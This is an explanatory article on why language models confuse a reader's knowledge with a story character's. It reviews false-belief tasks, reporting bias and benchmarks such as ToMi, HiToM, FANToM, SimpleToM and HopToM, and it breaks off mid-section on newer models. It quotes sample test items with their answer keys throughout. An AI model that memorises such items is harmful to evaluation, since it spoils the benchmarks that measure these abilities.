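# Why language models lose track of what characters know in sparse stories, and what reporting bias has to do with it

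## What a story says, what its reader infers and what its characters know

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and other mental states to someone and use these to predict what that person will do. Leslie (1994) credits the term to David Premack and Guy Woodruff's 1978 paper about chimpanzees. People also use this ability when they read. To follow a murder mystery, a reader has to separately track what the detective knows, what the murderer knows and what really happened.

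Researchers test language models' theory of mind with short stories in which some characters see an event and others miss it. A common error is to answer with what the reader knows instead of what the character knows. Sparse narratives leave the reader to infer changes in the world or who perceived them, so a model must also supply these missing facts before it can work out what anyone believes.

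### The false-belief task

A false belief is a character's belief that no longer matches the facts of the story, usually because something changed unseen. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a puppet play around such a belief in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted it into what psychologists now call the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to her box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child three questions:

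- Where will Sally look for her marble? (In the basket.)
- Where is the marble really? (In the box.)
- Where was the marble in the beginning? (In the basket.)

Only the question about Sally's search requires theory of mind. The other two are controls, which show whether the child has followed and remembered the events. According to Leslie, children by about age four attribute the false belief to Sally and correctly predict where she will search. Younger children tend to point to the box, where they know the marble is.

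The test depends on the child knowing something that Sally doesn't. If Sally had stayed in the room, a child who thought about what she knew and a child who simply reported the marble's location would both correctly answer "in the box". *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) takes this requirement from the psychological literature, where it is called "non-merging", and pairs it with a second, "mentalizing", which is that a simpler process, such as matching words in the question to words in the story, should not be enough to pass.

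Even on a well-built test, a correct answer can be produced in several ways. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish between giving the answers that people give and computing them in the same way. They compare the Sally-Anne test with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror and passes if it touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever its camera detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising anything.

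### Belief order

Belief order is the depth to which beliefs are nested. "Where is the marble?" is a zeroth-order question, because it concerns only the facts. "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is first order, and "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks the marble is?" is second order. In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) define a belief of order *k* as what one character thinks that a second thinks, and so on down to what the *k*-th character thinks about the world. In a simplified version of their notation, B(Sally) is Sally's picture of the world and B(Anne, Sally) is Anne's estimate of that picture. The order of the names matters, because B(Sally, Anne) is Sally's estimate of Anne's picture, which can be quite different.

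A second-order belief can be false even when everyone is right about the facts. Perner and Wimmer showed this in 1985 with a story about an ice-cream van. John and Mary see the van in the park, and the seller tells them he will stay there. Mary goes home. The seller then tells John that he is moving to the church, and on the way he meets Mary and tells her too. Both children now know where the van is, but John does not know that Mary knows. A listener who is asked where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream should answer "the park". Perner and Wimmer found that children of six and seven could answer correctly.

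Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, turned these experiments into written stories for computer programs. In each story, Sally and Anne enter a kitchen, the milk is in the fridge, and Anne moves it to the pantry. The versions differ in who is present. The containers are assumed to be transparent, so anyone who returns to the kitchen sees where the milk is.

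| Question | Sally stays | Sally leaves before the move | Sally leaves before the move and returns after Anne has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

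A program that always names the milk's current location gets both belief questions right when Sally stays and both wrong when she leaves and does not return. The two questions have different answers only when she returns, because Sally then knows the milk is in the pantry but Anne does not know that she knows.

### A sparse example

The following story, invented for illustration, has almost the same plot as the version in which Sally leaves and stays away:

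> Sally and Anne are in the kitchen. The milk is in the fridge. Sally takes the rubbish out. Anne moves the milk to the cupboard. Where will Sally look for the milk?

The natural answer is the fridge. Nematzadeh and colleagues' story contains the sentence "Sally exited the kitchen". Here Sally takes the rubbish out, and no sentence places her outside the kitchen or mentions that she missed the move. The reader fills this in, usually without noticing. Spelled out, the reader's additions are these:

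1. Sally knows at the start that the milk is in the fridge. A fridge door is opaque, so being in the kitchen is not quite enough. She must have looked inside at some point, or put the milk there herself.
2. When Sally takes the rubbish out, her location changes from the kitchen to somewhere outside it.
3. Anne stays in the kitchen.
4. The fridge and the cupboard are both in the kitchen, so the whole move takes place there.
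5. Sally has not come back when Anne moves the milk. People who take the rubbish out normally return within minutes, and the text gives no times.
6. From where she is, Sally cannot see the move.
7. Once the milk is in the cupboard, it is no longer in the fridge.
8. Nobody tells Sally about the move before she looks for the milk.
9. Sally therefore still believes that the milk is in the fridge.

Several of these additions are entity states. An entity state is the value of an attribute of a person or thing at one point in a story, such as the milk's location after the fourth sentence. An event that changes such a value is a state change, whether the text mentions the change, as with the milk's arrival in the cupboard, or leaves it out, as with Sally's departure.

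Whether Sally sees the move is a question of perspective-taking, which means working out which events a character perceived. It depends on the entity states but does not follow from them alone. If the story added that Sally glances back through the kitchen window just as Anne opens the cupboard, every location would stay the same, but the answer would change to the cupboard.

So the text contains four events or facts, the reader has those four and the additions listed above, and Sally has less than the reader because she doesn't know about the move to the cupboard. (Removing such an event from a model's input is called masking.) These differences also make errors hard to interpret, because different failures can produce the same answer. A model that answers "the cupboard" may have placed Sally still in the kitchen and reasoned correctly from there. It may have placed her outside but failed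 to conclude that she saw nothing. Or it may have worked out both facts and still given the milk's real location.

### Reporting bias

Writers leave these states out because readers do not need them. This follows what the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. As a result, text tends to omit the obvious and over-report the unusual, so word frequencies misrepresent how often things happen. This is called reporting bias. For example, Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, report that "murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed" in about a trillion words of web text.

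Gordon and Van Durme also suggest that some basic knowledge rarely appears in writing because people are born with it or learn it by moving around in the world. Their examples include the knowledge that going somewhere entails a change of location, that solid objects persist over time, and that people can see nearby things in daylight if nothing blocks the view. A reader needs all three to follow the milk story. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, apply the argument to language models. They propose that writers leave out what they and their readers both know, and that this probably limits how much social common sense a model can learn from text. They offer this as a likely explanation for poor results but do not demonstrate it.

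### Three benchmarks

Much of the evidence about language models comes from three benchmarks, that is, fixed sets of stories and questions with known answers.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) introduced ToMi, whose stories are generated by a program that fills in templates. The stories use only six kinds of sentence: someone enters a room, someone exits it, an object is somewhere, a person is somewhere, someone moves an object, or someone has an opinion about an object, which is included as a distraction. In one story, Benjamin, Abigail and Emily enter a crawlspace where a t-shirt is in the cupboard, Abigail exits, Emily moves the t-shirt to the basket, and Benjamin hates the coat. The program tracks every character's beliefs as it generates a story, and it continues until there are equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief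 and second-order false-belief stories. The questions cover reality, memory and beliefs up to second order, and the right answer is always the object's original or final location.

ToMi's stories are sparser than intended because they often leave out which room a container is in. Sclar and colleagues showed people a story in which Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, an object is in a basket, Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. The official answer is that Ethan still thinks the object is in the basket. When the object was a hat and the new container a box, 80% of the human answers matched this. With an apple and a pantry, only 20% did, presumably because people expect a pantry to be in a kitchen, where Ethan would see the apple arrive. To reach the official answer, a reader has to combine Oliver's location with the basket's and know that ToMi's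 characters never change rooms unless the move is stated. Sclar and colleagues therefore released a corrected version with added sentences such as "The basket is in the front yard".

The HiToM benchmark, introduced in *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), has longer stories and goes up to the fourth order. Each story has five characters and one to three chapters. In a chapter, characters enter a room together, and then each in turn moves an object or leaves it alone, and exits. Whoever exits first has seen the fewest moves. In half of the stories, characters in at least one chapter make deceptive claims about the object, either to everyone or to one listener in private. A listener believes such a claim only if the speaker left the room after the listener did and so might know more. Each story has five questions, one for each order from zero to four. One fourth-order question is where Isla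 thinks Emma thinks Lily thinks William thinks the melon is. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives 15 answer choices per question, so a random guess is right about 7% of the time.

FANToM uses conversations instead of narrated stories. Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid giveaway sentences such as "Carlos did not see this", which a narrator may add but real interactions rarely contain. They had a language model write 256 conversations about everyday topics, which crowd workers checked. Two or three people start talking, and others join and leave. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda mentions that her dog is a golden retriever. The model then has to answer what breed Kailey would think the dog is. The correct answer is that Kailey does not know, and the likely mistake is to answer "golden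 retriever". Other questions ask the model to list everyone who knows the breed, or to answer yes or no for each person, so that it cannot do well by handling only one question format. Belief questions are first or second order. Characters in FANToM can learn by hearing as well as seeing, whereas ToMi's characters learn only by seeing, as *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) points out.

The lengths in the table are averages from *EnigmaToM* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on all three benchmarks and used the corrected ToMi.

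| Benchmark | Form | Average length | Highest belief order | How a departure appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | generated story | about 10 events | second | "exited" |
| HiToM | generated event list in chapters | about 26 events | fourth | "exited" |
| FANToM | conversation | about 23 utterances | second | the speaker announces it |

Unlike the milk story, all three benchmarks mention departures. Xu and colleagues could therefore include in their prompt for generating entity states the rule that the events state every change of location. The benchmarks usually leave unstated that a person outside the room did not perceive what happened inside. HiToM supplies part of this inference in a note telling the model that a character witnesses everything in a room before exiting it, but Xu and colleagues used only the events and the questions. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore evidence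 that a model can infer what Sally knows from "Sally exited the kitchen". It is much weaker evidence that the model can infer what a character knows from the detail about the rubbish in the milk story.

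## How often models confuse the reader's knowledge with the character's

How often models make this mistake depends heavily on the test. On short stories that never mention what a character has missed, the best model predicts the character's next action correctly 69% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In a text game whose rules spell out who can see what, the best models make almost no mistakes. Models tend to do well only when the text or the question draws attention to what characters know.

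### Two tests that never mention knowledge

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, tested whether models can predict what a character will do next. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, in a park. Rufus runs into the trees and stops beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark calls the dog. The model has to choose whether Mark will look for Rufus or call 911. Mark cannot see the person, so the correct answer is that he will look for Rufus. A model that chooses the 911 call has used a fact that the reader knows but Mark doesn't.

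The test has 500 stories averaging 93 words. The researchers summarised stories from two fiction websites and had GPT-5 find, or add, a fact that a character could not know but would act on if they knew it. GPT-5 also wrote the two possible actions. Human annotators then revised about 40% of the items and deleted any phrase that gave away the character's ignorance.

This is harder than the Sally-Anne test in two ways. First, the question is about an action and doesn't mention what anyone thinks or knows. Second, nothing in the story changes. Sally's marble moves, so a model only has to choose between two places named in the text. The injured person is in the trees all along, so the text contains no outdated location to choose.

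In a second test, models must decide whether the plot of a longer story, about 600 words on average, contains a logical error. Half of the 1,000 stories are sound. In the other half, a character says or does something that depends on knowledge they could not have. In one, a girl called Beatrice helps an old woman with her chores and thinks of this as "secret witch training", but never says the phrase aloud. A duke later uses the same phrase. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus all found nothing wrong with the story.

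Guessing would score 50% in the first two columns of this table.

| | Next action correct | Plot-hole test, all stories | Sound stories accepted | Plot holes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 69% | 68% | 88% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 57% | 28% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 60% | 93% | 27% |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 57% | 62% | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 51% | 92% | 10% |
| People | 92% | 76% | 82% | 70% |

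When judging whether stories had plot holes, GPT-4o accepted almost every story, while Gemini 3 Pro objected to most, including 72% of the sound ones. The overall scores obscure this difference. The researchers also asked models and people to identify the faulty sentences, and scored their answers from 0 to 1 by overlap with the answer key. On the flawed stories, GPT-5.4 scored 0.12 and people 0.61. When the researchers highlighted both the faulty event and the fact the character could not have known, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.30 and people's to 0.86. Telling GPT-5.4 to consider what characters know raised its score further, to 0.61. So GPT-5.4 had some trouble finding the right passage in a long story, but more of its difficulty came from not looking for this kind of error.

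The same was true of many models on both tests. The standard prompts do not mention knowledge. Adding an instruction to focus on what the characters know raised accuracy by an average of 14.8 points on the next-action test and 12.6 points on the plot-hole test. With that instruction, the best next-action score was 85%.

Larger models did little better on the next-action test. Llama 3.1 scored 51% with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 55% with 70 billion. Qwen3 scored about 50% with either 8 or 32 billion, and the even larger Qwen3-Max scored 53%.

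The human figures come from only two undergraduates, who answered 50 questions per task. A score of 92% on 50 questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 97%. This interval is clearly above the best model's 69%, but it includes the 85% that the best model reached with the added instruction, which the two students did not receive. Two students are also too few to show much about how people vary.

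### Predicting the character or predicting the plot

A model that has Mark call 911 may be predicting where the plot is heading, rather than losing track of what he knows, because writers rarely put an injured person in the trees unless someone is going to find them. Yang and colleagues publish the reasoning that several models wrote for four of the stories, and this explanation fits some of the errors better than others.

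In one story, a hunter visits a vampire who has enchanted the rug by the fireplace so that it traps anyone who steps on it. The hunter leans his weapon against the wall and starts to negotiate. A reader would probably expect him to walk into the trap, which is the correct answer. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B had him stay away from the rug, and both explained that he needed to avoid the trap. In another story, the narrator is in an alien control room and cannot read the symbols on a green button, which mean that pressing it twice triggers a "recall". All six models had the narrator press it twice to escape, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the narrator knew to do this from the symbols. The models seem to have confused the reader's knowledge with the character's, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

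The other two stories are less clear. At a wedding, the bride has secretly planned a dance with a man from her past, and the question is whether he will stay for the toasts or slip away. The official answer is that he leaves. But a guest might stay for the toasts without knowing about the dance, so a model that chooses this answer has not necessarily attributed the bride's knowledge to him. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus both wrote that he did not know about the dance, but also that leaving suited a story about lost love. Expectations about plots can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. In the last story, the narrator means to leave David, and the question is whether he will go ahead with a public proposal. GPT-5 wrongly answered that he would hold back. One reason it gave was that the reunion felt strained, which David could have noticed himself.

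People given the same instructions as the models nearly always named what the character would do, so the question is clear enough for people to understand. Scores also barely changed when models wrote their own predictions instead of choosing between two options, so the options did not suggest the wrong action. The gain from the added instruction fits either explanation, because telling a model to consider what characters know also tells it to stop predicting the plot. A question that requires no prediction is a better check.

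### Knowing what a character knows and using it

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, included such a question in a benchmark of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story has three questions:

- Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
- Behaviour: will Mary pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay for them.)
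- Judgement: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so the reader has to know without being told that nobody can see through a Pringles can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those in which three annotators accepted every part. The scores below come from the 2026 version of the paper.

| | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
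|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Each question has two possible answers, so a model that guessed would score 50%. The models that score 10% or 15% on judgement fall far below that because they consistently call the purchase unreasonable, as it would be if Mary knew about the mould. Mary has already paid, so predicting the plot cannot explain their answers.

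The wording of the judgement question could explain some of the low scores. A model might take "reasonable" to mean "a good idea, given the facts", and buying mouldy chips is not a good idea. But when Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own answer to it in the prompt before the other questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgement score rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. That would be surprising if the model had simply been reading "reasonable" this way. GPT-4o's score rose only to 42.2%, so the wording may matter more there. On behaviour, the reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 96.9% and GPT-4o's to 82.8%.

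A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state changed three models' behaviour scores by only −2 to +6 points, whereas Yang and colleagues' instruction raised scores by an average of 14.8 points. The experiments used different models and stories, but the wording may also matter, since "mental state" is vaguer than what a particular character knows.

Scores also varied with the setting. Models predicted behaviour well in stories about healthcare products but much worse in several other settings, perhaps because safety training makes them more careful about medical topics. Testing models on only one type of story can therefore be misleading.

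A follow-up from October 2026, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, examines whether models lack the ability to use what they know about a character or have that ability but fail to apply it. Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of SimpleToM's awareness questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on the behaviour questions to 63.2%. Adding brief training just before each question, on an answered question from the same type of scenario, raised it to 69.7%. Much of the failure could therefore be corrected, and the reminder accounted for most of the improvement.

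The improvement did not always carry over between questions. When the prompt included an answered example instead, Llama's behaviour score rose to 66.0% but its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. A model that had started to consider what Mary knows should have improved on both. On DynToM, a benchmark about how people's mental states change over several scenes, the best of three models scored only 42.2% even when the prompt included a correct table of those states. The three models had only 7 to 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

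### Who knows what in a conversation

FANToM's conversations make it explicit when people come and go, and its questions are directly about who knows what. Under its strictest score, a model gets credit for a question set only if it answers every theory-of-mind question in the set correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 on this measure in 2023. In a 2026 rerun on 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. Humans scored 87.5 in the original study.

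Some of the rise since 2023 may come from a change in marking. The original study used simple text-matching rules and a numerical similarity measure, which can misjudge free-form answers, while the rerun used a language model, GPT-5.4-nano. The strict score also magnifies small error rates. If a model answered each question correctly 92% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all five questions in a set right only 66% of the time. Strict scoring magnifies people's errors in the same way, but their scores are nearly identical across question types. The models did much better when they chose between two descriptions of a belief than when they had to list everyone who knew something.

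The rerun found two types of failure. In the first, the model gives a character the reader's knowledge. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel arrives afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story. In the second, the model credits characters with too little knowledge. It leaves people out of its lists of who knows something unless the text explicitly shows that they took it in. In one case, GPT-5.5 gave too cautious an answer even though one listener had replied warmly to what a newcomer said and another had heard the reply. Because both failures can lower a model's score on FANToM, the score doesn't directly measure how often models give characters the reader's knowledge.

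Some answers in the key are also open to dispute. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives later and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes that Nina does not know the tradition, because she was not there when he described it. The model answered that Collin believes she does know it, which is correct if he has mistaken Nina for Elena.

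### A game in which the best models rarely fail

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (first posted in March), Ackerman (2026) had models play a text game in which they must act on what others know. The model and its teammate B play against C and D. In one scenario, C puts a ball in a box while B is watching, and B leaves the room. C then moves the ball to a bag and puts a banana in the box. The model can now tell or ask a player something, for a half-point penalty, or pass. B then has to name what is in the box, and a correct answer earns the team a point. B would otherwise say "ball", so the model should tell B about the banana. If the contents had not changed, the model should pass, because B would be right anyway.

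Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. The best of the models that were allowed to write out their reasoning before acting were nearly perfect on every task. Models that had to act immediately did worse. Those older than GPT-5 scored no better than chance, while the newest matched people on tasks about what other players know. None of the models that had to act immediately did notably better than chance at recognising their own ignorance. For example, a player who has left the room while others stay behind should ask B what is in the box now, but GPT-5 passed instead of asking.

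Many of these failures did not come from confusing the reader's knowledge with the character's. Models without reasoning often told B something that B already knew, which wastes half a point. Ackerman also asked the models what B believes is in the container, as in the Sally-Anne test, instead of having them choose an action. Six of the stronger models averaged 99.7% on this question without reasoning. The weaker GPT-4o Mini scored 16%, and all its wrong answers named what was really in the container.

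Another version replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. With the list, the stronger models' average score for telling B's true beliefs from false ones rose from 64.3% to 97.4%. These models could report what B believed when asked and choose the right action when given B's belief, but they often failed when they had to do both at once without writing anything down.

### What differs between the tests

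The table gives the best score in each test without reminders or added instructions.

| Test | Does the text make clear who perceived what? | What the question asks | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | no | what a character will do | 69% |
| Plot holes | no | whether the story has a logical error | 68% |
| SimpleToM awareness | no | whether a character knows something | 98.7% |
| SimpleToM behaviour | no | what a character will do | 84.1% |
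| SimpleToM judgement | no | whether an action was reasonable | 65.8% |
| FANToM rerun | mostly, through arrivals and departures | who knows or believes what | 67.4 (strict) |
| Ackerman's game | yes | which action to take | nearly 100%, with reasoning |

Under the rules of the game, players in the room are aware of everything that happens there and players outside are not. Each scenario also states who leaves and when. In the story about Mark, the reader has to realise that his view matters and then work out that trees block it. The awareness scores on SimpleToM suggest that models can usually work out what a character knows, because nearly every recent model answers correctly that Mary does not know about the mould. But the models often fail to consider her knowledge when the question is about something else.

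The game's questions are also about actions, but its rules and scoring make knowledge the obvious thing to think about. Success at the game is unlikely to come from memorised text, since Ackerman searched four large training datasets for twelve distinctive phrases from the game and found that most appeared rarely or never.

The kind of hidden fact may also affect scores. An injured person, mould or a trap gives a strong reason to act, and the wrong answer in each story is the action that the fact calls for. A banana in a box doesn't call for any particular action. This explanation is a guess, because Gu and colleagues had language models write the SimpleToM stories at different levels of severity but left the effect of harmfulness on scores to later research.

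### When longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning made a large difference in the game but a small one on the next-action test. GPT-5 scored 57% on next actions at its low reasoning setting and 58% at its high one. Kimi K2.5 scored 56% in its ordinary version and 57% in its reasoning version. DeepSeek's reasoning versions gained 7 or 8 points over the ordinary ones, but reached only 57%. The ordinary versions also wrote a short explanation before answering, so these scores show that writing more adds little, not that models would do as well if they wrote nothing. In the game, the models without reasoning wrote nothing before choosing an action.

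On SimpleToM, Gu and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step raised GPT-4o's behaviour score from 49.5% to 62.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 77.2%, but barely changed Llama 3.1 405B's. GPT-4o still made errors when reasoning step by step. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o listed the facts, assumed that the neighbour would know or suspect that there was a snake inside, and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control. None of its reasoning steps addressed whether the neighbour could see into the toolbox.

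In the game, by contrast, models used their reasoning to review who had been in the room. Reasoning appears to help a model work out what someone knows once it is considering that question, but it does not reliably lead the model to consider it.

### Newer models

The latest models in the next-action results are Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.4, and the latest in the SimpleToM results is GPT-5. Two papers from October 2026 cover later models, but on different sets of questions.

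*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly small or inexpensive models, which had to answer with only the label of an option. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7% on a selection of SimpleToM questions and 72.2% on a selection from FANToM. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 67.0% and 61.8%. GPT-3.5, from 2023, scored 55.2% and 77.6%, higher than GPT-5.6-Luna on both, so a newer model is not always better when it can't reason before answering. These scores depend heavily on the setup, however. Gu and colleagues measured an average of only 24.4% for GPT-3.5 on all of SimpleToM.

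*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests stronger models on a new benchmark, HopToM. The paper introduces the benchmark because many questions about nested beliefs are easier than they look. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan watch someone move a cake, and each knows that the others are watching. Then "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has the same answer as "Where is the cake?".

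To measure this, the researchers break a question into layers: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. For each layer, they find the latest event in the story that settles the answer. The question's effective order is the number of different events they find. In the cake example it is one, even though the belief order is four. Only three of HiToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four. A model that always named the object's real location would also answer half of HiToM's first-order questions correctly. On 85% of the fourth-order questions, the correct answer matches either the real location or the answer to a lower-order question. A model that confuses the reader's knowledge with a character's can therefore still score well on benchmarks meant to detect that confusion.

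In HopToM, each layer of every main question depends on a different event. The table shows accuracy when the models answered directly.

| | First order | Second order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 14.5% |

Recent models still misjudge what a single character believes when stories include deception, misperception and delayed information. Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the difficulty with nested beliefs. On the half of the benchmark written as narratives, GPT-6 Sol with reasoning scored 94% on first-order belief questions and 42% on fourth-order ones.

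When models answered a nested question wrongly, they often relied on an event that answered a shallower one, such as what Amy thinks instead of what Amy thinks Ben thinks. Like the Sally-Anne error, this confuses one perspective with another, but the knowledge can come from another character instead of the reader. People found the questions hard too, answering 33.3% of the main questions correctly in a small trial with three stories, and only about 9% at fourth and fifth order. They could not reread the stories, so their scores are not directly comparable with the models', but the results from You and colleagues show no sign of the large human advantage seen on the next-action test.

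## Which unstated inference goes missing

When a model gives a wrong answer, such as "the cupboard" in the milk story, researchers can look for the step that failed by adding one missing inference to the story and asking the question again. GPT-4 improved most when the story stated that a character who looks at a transparent container recognises what is inside. Newer models usually get that kind of story right without help, but they fail on stories in which a character only has to enter a room to see where something is. Some errors remain even when the text appears to contain everything a reader needs, so missing inferences are only part of the explanation.

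### Adding one inference at a time

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, often compare minimal pairs, which are texts that differ in one small respect. If readers respond differently to the two texts, that difference is probably the cause. The method also works on language models. In the milk story, a researcher could add one of these sentences after Anne moves the milk:

- Sally is out in the street.
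- Sally cannot see into the kitchen from the street.
- Sally does not know that Anne moved the milk.

Suppose a model keeps answering "the cupboard" until it gets the sentence about what Sally does not know. The model can use her ignorance once it is stated, but it did not infer it from where she was or what she could see.

The method has two weaknesses. A sentence about what Sally knows almost gives the answer away, so a correct answer after it is weaker evidence than a correct answer after a sentence about where she is. Any added sentence also lengthens the story and changes which words come last, and either change could affect a model's answer. The experimenter therefore needs control sentences that make the same changes without supplying the inference.

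### GPT-4 and the transparent container

The best-known use of this method on theory of mind is Michal Kosinski's, which adapts the unexpected-contents task that Josef Perner and colleagues gave to three-year-olds in 1987. In the original task, a child learns that a container holds something other than what its label suggests, and then predicts what another child will think is inside. In one of Kosinski's stories for language models, a container in a freezer is full of ice cream but has the label "jam". Anna has never seen the container before. She reads the label and is delighted to have found it. The model has to work out whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The answer is jam, because she must think that is what she has found. GPT-4 solved about 90% of these stories.

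In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed small story details that should reverse the answer. In one story, the container is transparent, so Anna can see the ice cream and must love ice cream. GPT-3.5 still gave the food named on the label a probability of 95%. Natalie Shapira and colleagues later tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a larger set of transparent-container stories, and each got only 18.8% right. Guessing would score 50%, so the models were consistently following the label.

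The models may have learned the usual pattern of these stories and repeated the usual answer. Or they may have been able to reason about Anna's beliefs but failed to make some ordinary inference about transparent containers. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested the second explanation by rewriting 14 of the stories to state the inferences the models might have missed. They collected 20 answers per story for each wording.

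| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" (starting version) | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
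| Control: Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |
| Control: Anna reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Adding that anyone can see inside the container made no difference, so the errors probably did not come from misunderstanding "transparent". Adding that Anna looks at the container doubled GPT-4's score but left it below chance. Whether she looked before or after reading the label mattered little, which suggests the gain did not come just from mentioning the container last. GPT-4 chose correctly most of the time only when the story added that Anna recognises the contents.

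The two controls test other explanations for that last jump. One is that the extra words might have weakened the label's influence by putting more distance between it and the question. GPT-4 scored only 27% when Anna recognises "what it says" instead of "what is inside", although the sentence is just as long. The other is that "recognises" might have helped because it refers to Anna's mind, in the same way as telling a model to consider what characters know. "Visualises" also refers to her mind, but it raised the score to only 56%.

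Neither control is perfect. "What it says" mentions the label again, which may have pushed GPT-4 towards the wrong answer. The version in which Anna only looks is a useful check, because it is nearly as long and scored 40%, far short of 90%. "Visualises what is inside" is ambiguous, since Anna could be seeing the ice cream or imagining jam. If GPT-4 sometimes took it to mean seeing, the 56% score overstates how much merely mentioning her mind helped.

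In their review chapter *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) interpret these results as a gap in models' knowledge of the world, not a failure to represent beliefs. They suggest that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag, making it harder for the model to infer that people notice what is in one. But if GPT-4 lacked only this physical knowledge, it should have improved when the story added that anyone can see inside, and it did not. It needed the connection between a visible object and a particular person's knowledge of it, which Pi and colleagues argue is itself a crucial part of theory of mind.

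The 90% score is also less impressive because "recognises what is inside" nearly states what Anna believes. The model only has to work out why she is delighted. GPT-3.5 scored only 54% even with that wording, so it probably had trouble with that step as well. People also find the transparent version hard, according to a 2024 study by James Strachan and colleagues that Pi and colleagues cite, so a low score alone does not distinguish models from people.

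### Newer models

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, so that models could not have memorised them, and gave them to GPT-5 and several other recent models. In one, a shoe box made of see-through cardboard contains toys but has a "Nike shoes" label. Jake, who loves shoes, finds the box and reads the label. The text adds that "you can see what is inside", but never mentions that Jake looks at the toys or recognises them.

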